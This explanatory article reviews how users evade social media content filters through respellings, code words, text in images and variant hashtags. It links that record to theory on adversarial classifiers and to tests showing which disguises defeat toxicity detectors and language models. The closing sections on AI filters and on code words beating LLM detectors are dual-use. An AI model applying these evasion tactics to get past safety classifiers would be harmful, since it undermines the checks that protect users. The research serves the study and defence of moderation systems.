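# How users evade social media moderation, and what that suggests about filters on AI systems

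## How automated moderation works and how users get around it

Content moderation is the set of rules and procedures a social media platform uses to remove, hide or demote users' posts. On large platforms, software does most of this work. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of all uploads, and that automated systems made about 153 million of those removals. Users who lose posts, or expect to, try to get around the filters by misspelling words, substituting other words, putting text inside pictures and disguising hashtags. These users include people who sell drugs, promote self-starvation or teach sex education. AI developers now place similar filters around their own products, so the record on social media is also evidence of how long such filters stay effective.

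### The path of a post

When someone uploads a short video with a caption, a few hashtags and a soundtrack to TikTok, most of the checking happens before anyone else can watch it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, lists keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio among the signals its systems examine. The company does not publish its settings, and some of the steps below may run at the same time.

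The simplest check compares the caption and hashtags with a keyword list. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach describe two weaknesses of such lists in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). Users can work out which words are on the list and avoid exact matches. The list also catches innocent words that contain a profanity, such as "association". A few lines of pattern-matching code can fix that error, but matching a word against a list doesn't show whether it is acceptable in a particular sentence. TikTok also uses its lists to find variations of forbidden words, so a trivial respelling may not get past them.

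The platform also compares the video with known material. It converts the file into a hash, a short string of data that works as a fingerprint, and looks for a match in a database. An ordinary cryptographic hash would miss altered copies, because changing the colour of one pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore prefer perceptual hashes, which capture features such as the shapes in an image or the frequencies in a recording and change little when someone rotates or rescales the file. This matching faced a hard test in March 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Gorwa and colleagues report that people uploaded versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload and added fingerprints of some 800 different versions to a database that it shares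 with other companies. About 300,000 copies still got past the upload check, even though Facebook was actively looking for this one video.

Most posts match nothing in any database, and for these the platform relies on a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text, image or video is to break a given rule. Engineers train it on many examples that people have labelled, and it generalises from them to material that no one has reviewed. Early text classifiers treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Later ones represent each word by the words that usually appear around it, so terms with similar uses have similar representations. TikTok has also started to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for the same job.

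Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes a prediction and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. That decision usually depends on a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. TikTok removes a video automatically when confidence is high, mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity and youth safety, and passes uncertain cases to its moderators. Facebook's classifier for terrorist content worked the same way. A higher score moved a post up the reviewers' queue, and a very high one removed it outright. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, a post's place in Meta's queue also depends on its potential for offline harm and its likely reach. When TikTok demotes a video, it leaves the video up but bars it from the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, and may make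 it harder to find in search.

A video that passes can still be removed later if other users report it or a high view count triggers another review by a moderator. Moderators' decisions become training data for the classifier, and staff add new keywords as they discover them. Some checks cover more than a single post. TikTok blocks or redirects hashtags and searches that have become overwhelmingly associated with violations, and it looks at behavioural signals, such as fake likes or automated posting, which users can't hide by rewording a caption.

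### Thresholds and errors

Every threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a permitted post that the filter removes, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses. Suppose users publish 100,000 posts in an hour and 100 of them break a rule. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter removes 70 violating posts and 10 permitted ones, which makes 10 false positives and 30 false negatives. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.6, the filter removes 90 violating posts and 210 permitted ones. It catches 20 more violations but also removes 200 more permitted posts, and the share of removals that are correct falls from 87.5% to 30%.

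The 210 mistakes are only about 0.2% of the permitted posts, but they outnumber the correct removals because there are 999 permitted posts for every violating one. Removing or refusing content that the rules allow is called over-blocking.

Moderation mistakes look much more common as a share of removals than as a share of all posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was wrong, but these mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of all posts on Facebook and Instagram. By the end of June 2026, the share of correct removals averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Social Media Today reported a higher figure of 97.6% for TikTok's automated decisions in the European Union in late 2025, though the two companies may not measure the same thing.

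Platforms choose how confident a filter must be before it removes something. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would set this threshold much higher. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him calling the change a trade-off and accepting that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

None of these percentages counts disguised posts that slipped through. The closest measure of misses is what Meta calls prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks a rule. It is based on samples that reviewers label, and it depends heavily on how well they label them. When prevalence rose for nudity and for graphic violence in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed most of the rise to better training and procedures for its reviewers. A reviewer who does not recognise a code word presumably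 marks the post as permitted, so a violation missed by the filter is also left out of the estimate. Platform statistics are therefore weak evidence on evasion, even if they are useful on error in general.

### Four forms of evasion

Adaptive users are those who change their behaviour in response to what a filter blocks. Their methods of evasion differ mainly in which part of the moderation system they exploit, and so in how a platform can respond.

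Users can get past a keyword list by altering a word's spelling. The standard example is "seggs" for "sex". Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Among the New Words*, a survey of new vocabulary in the journal *American Speech*, explain the related form "seggsy" as an ordinary sound pattern of the language used in a new context. Leetspeak relies on appearance rather than sound, swapping letters for similar-looking digits or symbols, such as a dollar sign for an S. In either case a human reader recognizes the word at once, but a search for the exact string finds nothing. A classifier may also miss the word if its training examples contained only the usual spelling. Platforms can respond fairly easily, by having staff add the new spelling to the list or software turn symbols back into letters before the check, but new respellings are also easy to invent. Those based on sound can draw on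 the whole sound system of a language, which is why Hughes and colleagues decline to name a most common one.

Substituted words and emoji are harder to moderate. "Unalive", used for "kill" or "dead", has no older, innocent meaning, so a platform could add it to its keyword list, but the filter would then also catch videos about suicide awareness that use the word. Everyday words used in a new sense are harder still. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, searched the platform for 70 well-known substitutes to find people to interview, and had to discard videos that used a term literally. "Swimmers" could mean vaccinated people or people swimming. A keyword list cannot separate the two, so a classifier has to infer the sense from context. Emoji raise the same problem, since the watermelon stands for support for the Palestinian cause in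 some posts and for fruit in others.

Text placed inside an image or a video avoids text checks unless the platform first runs software that extracts the words. In 2018 the internet researcher Emily van der Nagel used the name "screenshotting" for one version of this, in which a user shares a picture of a post instead of its searchable text. Pictures of text also make the matching stage harder. Meta illustrates this with an image of a false health headline, a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Matching that is too loose removes the true version, while matching that is too strict misses the screenshot. Video users can also use gestures and spoken words, and several of the creators whom Klug and colleagues interviewed expected novel forms such as these to be harder for TikTok to moderate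 than writing, though this was a belief and not a measurement. TikTok's own list of tools includes models for images and for audio, so automated review can now reach a picture of a word.

Users disguise hashtags to get around blocks on tags and search terms. A variant tag is an altered spelling of a hashtag that a platform has restricted, such as "thynspo" for "thinspo", a label for images that promote extreme thinness. Unlike other respellings, a variant tag is meant to help strangers find each other's posts, so it is of little use until enough people know it. Its use also leaves a public trail, which researchers followed on Instagram after the platform restricted the original tags.

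People combine these methods, for instance by putting a respelled word in on-screen text and a substitute in the caption. Linguists use finer categories, and Hughes and colleagues cite seven for TikTok alone. Those categories describe how people form the words, not which checks the words get past.

### From leetspeak to algospeak

Disguised spelling is older than social media platforms. One form, leetspeak, developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, the dial-up message boards that preceded the web, where "elite" status gave a user access to restricted folders and chat rooms. One theory is that users developed it to get past text filters that the boards' operators used to discourage talk of hacking. It was at least as much a way to show who belonged. Automated moderation also predates the platforms. In 1993, a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation was accidentally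 released on Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

Chinese internet users have probably been rewording posts to get past filters for longer than anyone else. The state backs the keyword list, and a mistake can have far worse consequences than a deleted post. Hughes and colleagues describe how critics of President Xi Jinping constantly invent new devices as the authorities censor each one. Users compared him to Winnie the Pooh until bans followed. Others wrote the characters for "narrow-necked bottle", *xì jǐng píng*, which sound much like his name. Linguists were following this well before English had a word for it. Language Log's *Algospeak* (2022), a post about the new term, notes that the blog's earlier posts on censorship had mostly concerned the Chinese internet.

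The term "algospeak", a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", dates from about 2021. An article by Taylor Lorenz in the *Washington Post* made it widely known in April 2022, defining it as code words or turns of phrase that keep posts from being removed or down-ranked. The usual definition now covers imagined moderation as well as real. Platforms do not publish their lists of restricted words, so users guess, and some disguise words on sites that do not monitor text. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), found that on TikTok the habit had spread to posts at little risk of removal, where it served as a joke, a comment or a sign of political allegiance. Seeing "seggs" in a caption therefore does not show that a filter would have blocked "sex".

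Algospeak also differs from a secret code, although the two overlap. Someone who writes "unalive" wants every human viewer to understand and only the software to miss it, while a dealer who uses a private sign for a drug wants most humans, including moderators and police, to miss it too. Algospeak reaches many people because it is public, but that also makes it easy to find. Klug and colleagues compiled their list of 70 terms from news stories and public posts, and a platform's staff can do the same. A private code is harder to find but reaches few people, and it fails once it becomes popular. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, some users began to write "camping" for travel to another state for the procedure, and the news soon reported it widely. "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is", the academic Kari Nixon told NBC News, in a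 remark that Hughes and colleagues quote. This applies only partly to algospeak, which can keep working after it becomes well known as long as software understands it less well than people do. It is unclear whether software still lags in this way, since Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's newest systems as understanding fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The results published there cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so the claim about code words rests only on the company's description.

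### Filters on AI systems

An AI filter is a classifier that checks the requests people send to an AI system, the answers it produces, or both. If the score passes a threshold, the developer's software can refuse the request, withhold the answer or flag the exchange for a person to review. People compare these filters to platform moderation because the parts are largely the same and both involve a trade-off between missed violations and over-blocking. The legal language is similar too. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which collects clauses from terms of service, sets TikTok's clause on automated tools and human moderators beside similar ones from OpenAI, the chatbot company Character.AI and the French developer Mistral AI. Users trying to evade either system need wording that gets past a classifier but can still be understood, by other people in the case of algospeak and by the AI model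 in the case of a disguised request.

How much AI developers can learn from social media moderation depends on how long the platforms' filters kept working once users started to adapt. It also depends on whether blocking an activity stopped it or led to displacement, where users move to another wording, format, account, platform or tool.

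## What theory predicts about filters and users who adapt

Engineers usually test a classifier on labelled posts that were not used to train it. If it catches 90% of the violations in that sample, they expect it to catch roughly 90% on the platform. That is reasonable while people keep writing as they did when the sample was collected, but the filter gives some of them a reason to change. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes the general problem. People who want a favourable decision alter the classifier's input, so the data it receives in use no longer resemble the test data, and its accuracy falls.

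Engineers have methods for updating a classifier as language changes for reasons unrelated to moderation, but those methods don't solve this problem, because here the change is a response to the classifier. Adaptive users alter the features that got their posts blocked, so the filter's test score is predictably too high. The error grows as the filter relies more on features that are easy to change.

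### A game between a spammer and a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early analysis, treated email spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and a spammer who can alter messages before they reach the filter. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change, because a message altered too heavily no longer sells anything.

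The owner moves first and trains an ordinary filter on mail that no one has tampered with. The filter scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring the total below the threshold. The spammer turns message *x* into *x′* only if *W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*, where *W* is the total cost of the changes and Δ*U* is the gain from getting through instead of being blocked. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

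The owner replies with a second filter that accounts for the spammer's calculation. For each incoming message, this filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly this one and adds up their probabilities. An innocent-looking message can still score high if it is what a well-disguised advertisement would look like.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. They set the spammer's gain from getting a message through at 20 units and deducted one unit for each word changed, so up to about 20 changes per message were worthwhile. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, and all 481 when the spammer could add a few unrelated words, even though the sales pitch stayed intact. The second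 filter missed 164 with synonyms and 93 with added words. Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages in any of these runs.

The recovery depended on conditions that favored the second filter. It was built with exact information about which changes the spammer could make and how much each one reduced the spammer's gain, while the spammer kept assuming the ordinary filter was in place. Even so, the second filter missed a third of the spam when the spammer used synonyms, which are the closest of these tricks to algospeak. The synonyms also came from a fixed dictionary, whereas social media users can invent words.

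Dalvi and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by running the game for several rounds. After each one, the spammer learned a new model of the filter from its latest decisions, and the filter adapted to the spammer. The filter that anticipated the spammer did better than an ordinary one in every round, but performance kept alternating between two levels. The innocent words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the retrained filter no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and after the next retraining the filter treated them as innocent again, so the spammer could reuse them. Each model learned only from the most recent round, so keeping older examples in the training data might dampen the swings. A keyword list that never drops an entry avoids this problem, but it keeps blocking words after their hidden meaning has gone out of use.

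### What decides who gains

The spammer's rule includes two of the conditions that matter, the effort or risk of an attempt and the value of getting through. On a social media platform, an attempt may take a few seconds of typing, and a user can repeat it. If each version of a post has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, someone who tries ten versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A person selling drugs may well think that worth the effort, while someone who wanted to make a crude joke will probably give up after the first removal. Platforms can make each attempt riskier by suspending accounts after repeated violations, because a user with an established following could lose it.

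The money and effort needed to adapt also change in response to the filter. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Something similar probably happens with disguised wording. The first person to use a new spelling has to make readers understand it, but everyone who copies it later can use it with almost no effort.

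Spammers who don't know how a filter works can still learn to evade it by seeing which messages it blocks. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely, which is rarely true. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, instead assumed that the spammer could submit test messages and see the verdicts. They proved that, for a common family of simple filters, a spammer can find a message that passes and is close to the one they want to send, and that the number of tests this takes stays manageable as the filter considers more features. Some more complicated rules would force the spammer to guess blindly.

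Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, gives this kind of feedback by replacing blocked words in its chat with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about two million messages from four of its games and closely studied 94 users who each had at least seven blocked messages. These users reworded their messages after visible blocks and refined the wording over successive attempts. The sample covers only persistent users, so it doesn't show how many others gave up. A small group accounted for most of the blocked messages, so Kaushik and colleagues recommend slower and more thorough checks for accounts that the filter has repeatedly stopped.

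Hiding the rules to prevent evasion can lead a platform to make more mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. People who know the current rule leave their features alone when no change would help, so the decision-maker sees their true features. People who are guessing make changes that don't help them, and many people with different original features end up looking the same. In some cases the number of mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old classifiers, so a γ of 0.9 gives a factor of ten. The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that secrecy usually hurts a platform.

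The remaining condition is the speed of updates. If users need two days to agree on a new spelling after the platform blocks the old one, and the platform needs 14 days to notice and block the new one, the filter works for two days out of every 16, or 12.5% of the time. If the platform needs only one day, the filter works for two days out of every three. A test on a fixed set of posts would not show this difference, because the classifier is equally accurate in both cases.

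Users may also respond to a filter by complying with it. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that sets its filter first and users who then choose what to post. Each user wants to follow a harmful trend for the attention it brings, but also wants to stay close to what they originally meant to say. If the filter would block a user's preferred version, the user may settle for the nearest version that passes, so posts cluster just inside the filter's boundary. In this model that is partly a good outcome because a post with a lower score is milder, whereas in the spam game the added words changed the score without changing the advertisement.

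The two models make different predictions about adaptation because their scores measure different things. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) formally compares the best classifier before people adapt with the best one afterwards. The first classifier can stay accurate after people adapt if it relies on features that cause the outcome. Spelling does not make a post harmful, so a filter that depends on spelling has little protection of this kind.

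In both approaches, stricter filters can harm people who follow the rules. Ahmadi and colleagues find that a filter restrains the trend most when its boundary runs through the densest part of what people post, where it also threatens much permitted speech. They demonstrate this trade-off on synthetic data, not on a real platform. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports a related problem with classifiers trained to withstand gaming. These classifiers are more accurate when people game them, but they can wrongly reject people who would never have tried. Those people must then either manipulate the classifier too or accept the wrong decision. On a social media platform, tougher filters would therefore push rule-abiding users towards algospeak.

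### Where blocked activity can go

In all these models, a blocked post disappears. Criminologists have long worried that a crime prevented in one place will instead move somewhere else. They call this displacement, and they usually divide it into changes of place, time, target, method and offence. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives examples of each. Offenders moved to nearby streets when police patrolled the original ones, or waited if they thought the patrols were temporary. After a scheme to mark household property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose. Pirates changed their tactics when ships and ports increased their guard. In one area with new burglary-prevention devices, thefts of vehicles and bicycles went up.

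On social media, new wording and new formats are changes of method. A replacement account is also best treated as a change of method, since the same person does the same thing with a different tool. A move to another platform is a change of place. Some criminologists add a sixth type, in which new offenders take over an opportunity that others have lost. If a platform bans a drug dealer but buyers keep searching there, another seller may replace the dealer.

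The starting point for evidence on how often any of this happens is a 2009 review by the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, which examined 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding in particular situations, such as better locks or lighting. The table shows the review's results alongside the online equivalents. The results are taken from *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The last column counts cases of "diffusion of benefits", the criminologists' term for crime also falling outside the area, period or type of offence that a measure targeted.

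| What changes | Equivalent for a blocked post | Times examined | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Place | Another platform, or a private group on the same one | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | A different violation, such as a scam instead of drug sales | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | A different audience or set of victims | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | New wording, format or account | 49 | 22% | 12% |
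| Time | Waiting for an enforcement drive to end | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All types | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore the exception, and benefits spread about as often. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented in the target area, and on average less crime moved than was prevented. The percentages are rough because the reviewers recorded whether results were "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating them as a general guide. Displacement is also easy to miss when offenders move to another jurisdiction or switch to crimes that victims seldom report.

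Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) offers two explanations for why a measure against some crimes can also reduce others it doesn't target, even though offenders still have those opportunities. Offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, and they overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become. A filter could similarly lead someone who loses one post to avoid the whole subject. That would improve safety if the person were a drug dealer, but a health educator who reacted the same way would give up permitted speech, and a count of removed posts would not include that loss.

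### What later reviews found

Later reviews mostly support the earlier conclusion. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than individual trouble spots and found that displacement was not common there either. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of police work concentrated on small high-crime places. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder, and benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than crime was to move there.

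CREST's review, which covers research up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%), and signs of spreading benefits in 30 of 33. The 55% is higher than Guerette and Bowers' 2009 figure, but the two reviews counted differently. CREST counted a study if it found any form of displacement, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each examination separately, and a single study could contain several. The gap therefore doesn't show that displacement has doubled since 2009. Both figures measure how often studies found displacement, not the share of crime that moved.

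The most serious challenge to the optimistic view is an experiment in Bogotá. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to extra policing, extra city services, both or neither for eight months. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets, and that they could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. One interpretation they propose is that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. The experiment covers only one city, but its size and random assignment make it hard to dismiss.

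According to the police guide, displacement is more likely when offenders are motivated, familiar with the alternatives and close to other opportunities. All three factors are reasons to be cautious about applying the crime figures to social media. A burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets and escape routes, but a user can change a spelling without leaving the page, and many people already have accounts on several platforms. Only 49 of the 572 examinations in the 2009 review concerned change of method, the category that covers most algospeak. The crime research is therefore good evidence that blocked activity does not always move in full, but weak evidence of how often users reword a blocked post.

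### Calculating the net reduction

Suppose users write 1,000 harmful posts, and a filter catches 90% of the plain ones and 40% of the disguised ones. If every post were plain, 100 would remain visible. If users disguised 80% of them, the filter would catch 180 of the 200 plain posts and 320 of the 800 disguised ones, leaving 500 visible.

Now suppose that 40% of the 500 blocked posts reappear on another platform with a quarter of the audience. If harm depends only on the number of viewers, those 200 posts do as much harm as 50 on the original platform. The total harm is then equivalent to that of 550 posts, so the net reduction is 45%, half the 90% measured in the test on plain posts. Disguise accounts for 40 of the 45 percentage points lost, and movement to the other platform accounts for five.

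The same calculation works for other numbers:

net reduction = *b* × (1 − *r* × *a*)

Here *b* is the share of harmful posts that the filter blocks, *r* is the number of reappearances per blocked post, and *a* is the size of the new audience relative to the old one. In the example, 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.45.

Displacement cancels the benefit when *r* × *a* reaches 1. If 40% of blocked posts still reappear, the new audience would have to be 2.5 times as large as the original one for those 200 posts to do as much harm as the 500 that were blocked. If the new audience is still a quarter the size of the original, there would be a net reduction of 37.5% even if every blocked post reappeared. But a smaller audience can be more dangerous if its members are more likely to act on what they see. If each view on the new platform did ten times as much harm, the 200 reappearing posts would again cancel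 the whole benefit.

Deterrence would instead increase the net reduction in harm. If a tenth of the original posts never appeared because their authors expected a block, and all the other rates stayed the same, the remaining harm would be equivalent to 495 posts and the net reduction would rise to 50.5%. The example also assumes that readers understand a disguised post as easily as a plain one, although heavier disguise tends to make posts harder for both readers and filters to recognize. Realistic values for *r* and *a* have to come from studies that follow users after a ban.

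## Controlled tests of detectors on disguised language

The formula for net reduction depends on *b*, the share of harmful posts that a filter blocks, which laboratory tests can help estimate. Researchers take posts whose meaning they know, disguise them, and count how many a detector still catches. This fills a gap in the platforms' own statistics, which leave out disguised posts that nobody noticed. Most tests use insults, hate speech or false health claims, so their results may not apply to posts about drug sales or posts that promote self-harm.

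### Small edits defeated early classifiers

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released Perspective, a free service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. That February, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine sample comments from the service's website and made small changes to the offensive words. Doubling one letter in "idiot" cut one comment's score from 84% to 20%. Across the nine comments, scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%.

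Perspective also made the opposite mistake, giving high scores to harmless comments. When Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not", so that a comment said people were not stupid, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The service seemed to respond more to insulting words than to the meaning of the sentence, which would explain both results. However, nine hand-picked comments are not enough to establish how often such edits work. The service also handled random misspellings somewhat better.

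In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test on seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research. Five process text as whole words and two as short runs of characters. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rule) with recall (the share of violating posts that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 1.

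On unaltered text, the word-based classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.76 at finding hate speech. Simple leetspeak reduced their scores to between 0 and 0.19, because words spelled with digits were not in their training data. The character-based classifiers' scores fell only from 0.75 to about 0.6, since most of the letters around each digit remained.

Gröndahl and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on altered examples. This worked well against leetspeak, with six of the seven classifiers returning to within 0.02 of their original score or exceeding it. The substitutions were always the same, so most of the altered words had already appeared in the retraining data. When the edit was to delete all the spaces, retraining didn't help the word-based classifiers, because each comment became a single long "word" that no training set would contain. The character-based classifiers recovered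 fully from the same edit. How well a defence works therefore depends on whether the next disguise resembles the last one, and on whether the classifier processes text as words or as characters.

They also re-entered Hosseini's altered comments into Perspective. The comments had scored 0.02–0.20 in 2017 and now scored 0.38–0.94, so Jigsaw had evidently improved the service. But a new combination of edits brought all nine below 0.40, the threshold under which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic. Within about 18 months, a commercial filter had become largely able to detect the old disguises but failed against new ones, much as the filter did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam game.

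A single score for a whole test set hides which posts a classifier gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test cases sorted into 29 types, each of which checks one ability of the classifier. They chose the types after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Five of the types alter the spelling of hateful statements. Others contain harmless sentences that look hateful, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

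Perspective caught 98.6% of openly hateful statements in ordinary spelling, 74% of those with spaces between the letters of a word, and 68.2% of those in leetspeak. Two classifiers built on BERT, a language model of the time, caught only 44–48% of the leetspeak statements. Perspective also wrongly flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it. Lowering its threshold to catch more leetspeak would have increased these errors.

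### Newer models read altered spellings but still over-block

Large language models have removed much of the difficulty with spelling. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) includes a check in which models had to give the standard form of each unconventional spelling. Most got every one right, and only one small model scored below 90%. This task is easier than moderation because the prompt told the models that each word was a variant, but the results show that familiar respellings no longer make a word unrecognizable to them.

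*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports errors on HateCheck's test cases for three newer models. Meta's Llama-3 missed 5.9% of hateful statements in leetspeak, compared with Perspective's earlier 31.8%. Mistral missed 27% and Flan-T5 missed 22%. Llama-3 also wrongly flagged 93.75% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it, an even higher share than Perspective had. Some of its success with leetspeak may therefore come from flagging almost anything that contains hateful words. Such a model would look like a clear improvement in tests that count only missed violations.

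Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, so it is hard to say how much it improved over the years. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2023, researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two studies that used Perspective in different years may therefore have tested different classifiers.

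Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. One reason it gives is that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after the closure nobody will be able to test how the classifier handles a spelling that isn't in that collection.

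Language also changes when nobody is trying to evade a filter. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best overall result, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 posts to 0.60 for 2022 posts. The researchers suggest that models depend too much on older meanings of words.

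Part of the fall probably came from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the sample. One of the 20 models found no hateful posts in any year, and its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that the hateful share fell from about half to roughly 30%. When hateful posts become rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong, so its F1 score on hateful posts falls even if it distinguishes the two kinds of post as well as before. The size of the decline is therefore weak evidence that the models had fallen behind.

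This problem affects their comparison of rankings less. Models that did well on HateCheck did no better than others on the Reddit posts. The correlation was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.59 to 0.13, so there may be no relationship. In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined one that kept the meaning. GPT-4o's classification changed in 9.4% of cases and Perspective's in only 2.9%. Bigger and newer models were not reliably more consistent across these replacements.

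### Disguise and comprehension

To be useful, a disguised post has to evade the detector and still make sense to readers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) models both effects together. The user chooses a level of disguise, *d*, which in the paper's experiment is roughly the number of altered words. Understandability, *U*, is the expected share of readers who work out the intended meaning, counting only altered versions that preserve that meaning. Detectability, *D*, is the probability that the detector flags the post.

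As *d* rises, understandability follows a falling S-shaped curve:

*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(*α*(*d* − *β*)))

Here *β* is the midpoint, the level of disguise at which half the readers still understand, and *α* sets how steeply comprehension falls around it. Readers who share slang or a history of conversation can follow heavier disguise, so they have a larger *β*. For detectability the definition is

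*D*(*d*) = Pr(the detector flags the post at level *d*)

and Fillies and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their detection results. The evader wants the value of *d* that maximises

*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

Multiplying the share of readers who understand a disguised post by the share of such posts the detector misses gives the share of the intended effect that remains. If 60% of readers understand the post and the detector misses half of such posts, 30% of the effect remains.

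To test the model, they wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 of 10–15 words each, for instance that masks starve the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o confirmed that it recognised each one as misinformation and picked out the six words that most influenced its verdict. A researcher then altered the statements word by word, starting with the most influential, until about half of each sentence had changed. That gave five levels of disguise. The researcher did this with seven strategies:

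- respelling a word so that it is no longer a real word, as in leetspeak
- respelling it as a different real word
- abbreviating it
- replacing it with an emoji
- paraphrasing it
- using another word as a code
- spelling it by sound

This produced 700 disguised statements (20 × 7 × 5). Seven language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, performed two tasks on them. In the detection task, each model judged whether a statement contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, it had to recover the original form of each altered word, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

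In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, detection fell steadily as disguise increased, and comprehension fell steadily in 33. The strategy mattered more than the model. Six of the seven models still caught more than half of the statements when five words were altered with leetspeak or similar respellings, and the result was similar for five models with spelling by sound. Fillies and colleagues think this is because the substitutions are so well established, which agrees with the earlier finding that models can restore unconventional spellings.

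Code words had a much stronger effect. The seven models missed half of the statements at levels ranging from 1.7 to 3.7 code words. They recovered only half of the hidden words at lower levels, between 0.5 and 1.2 code words, so comprehension failed before detection in every model.

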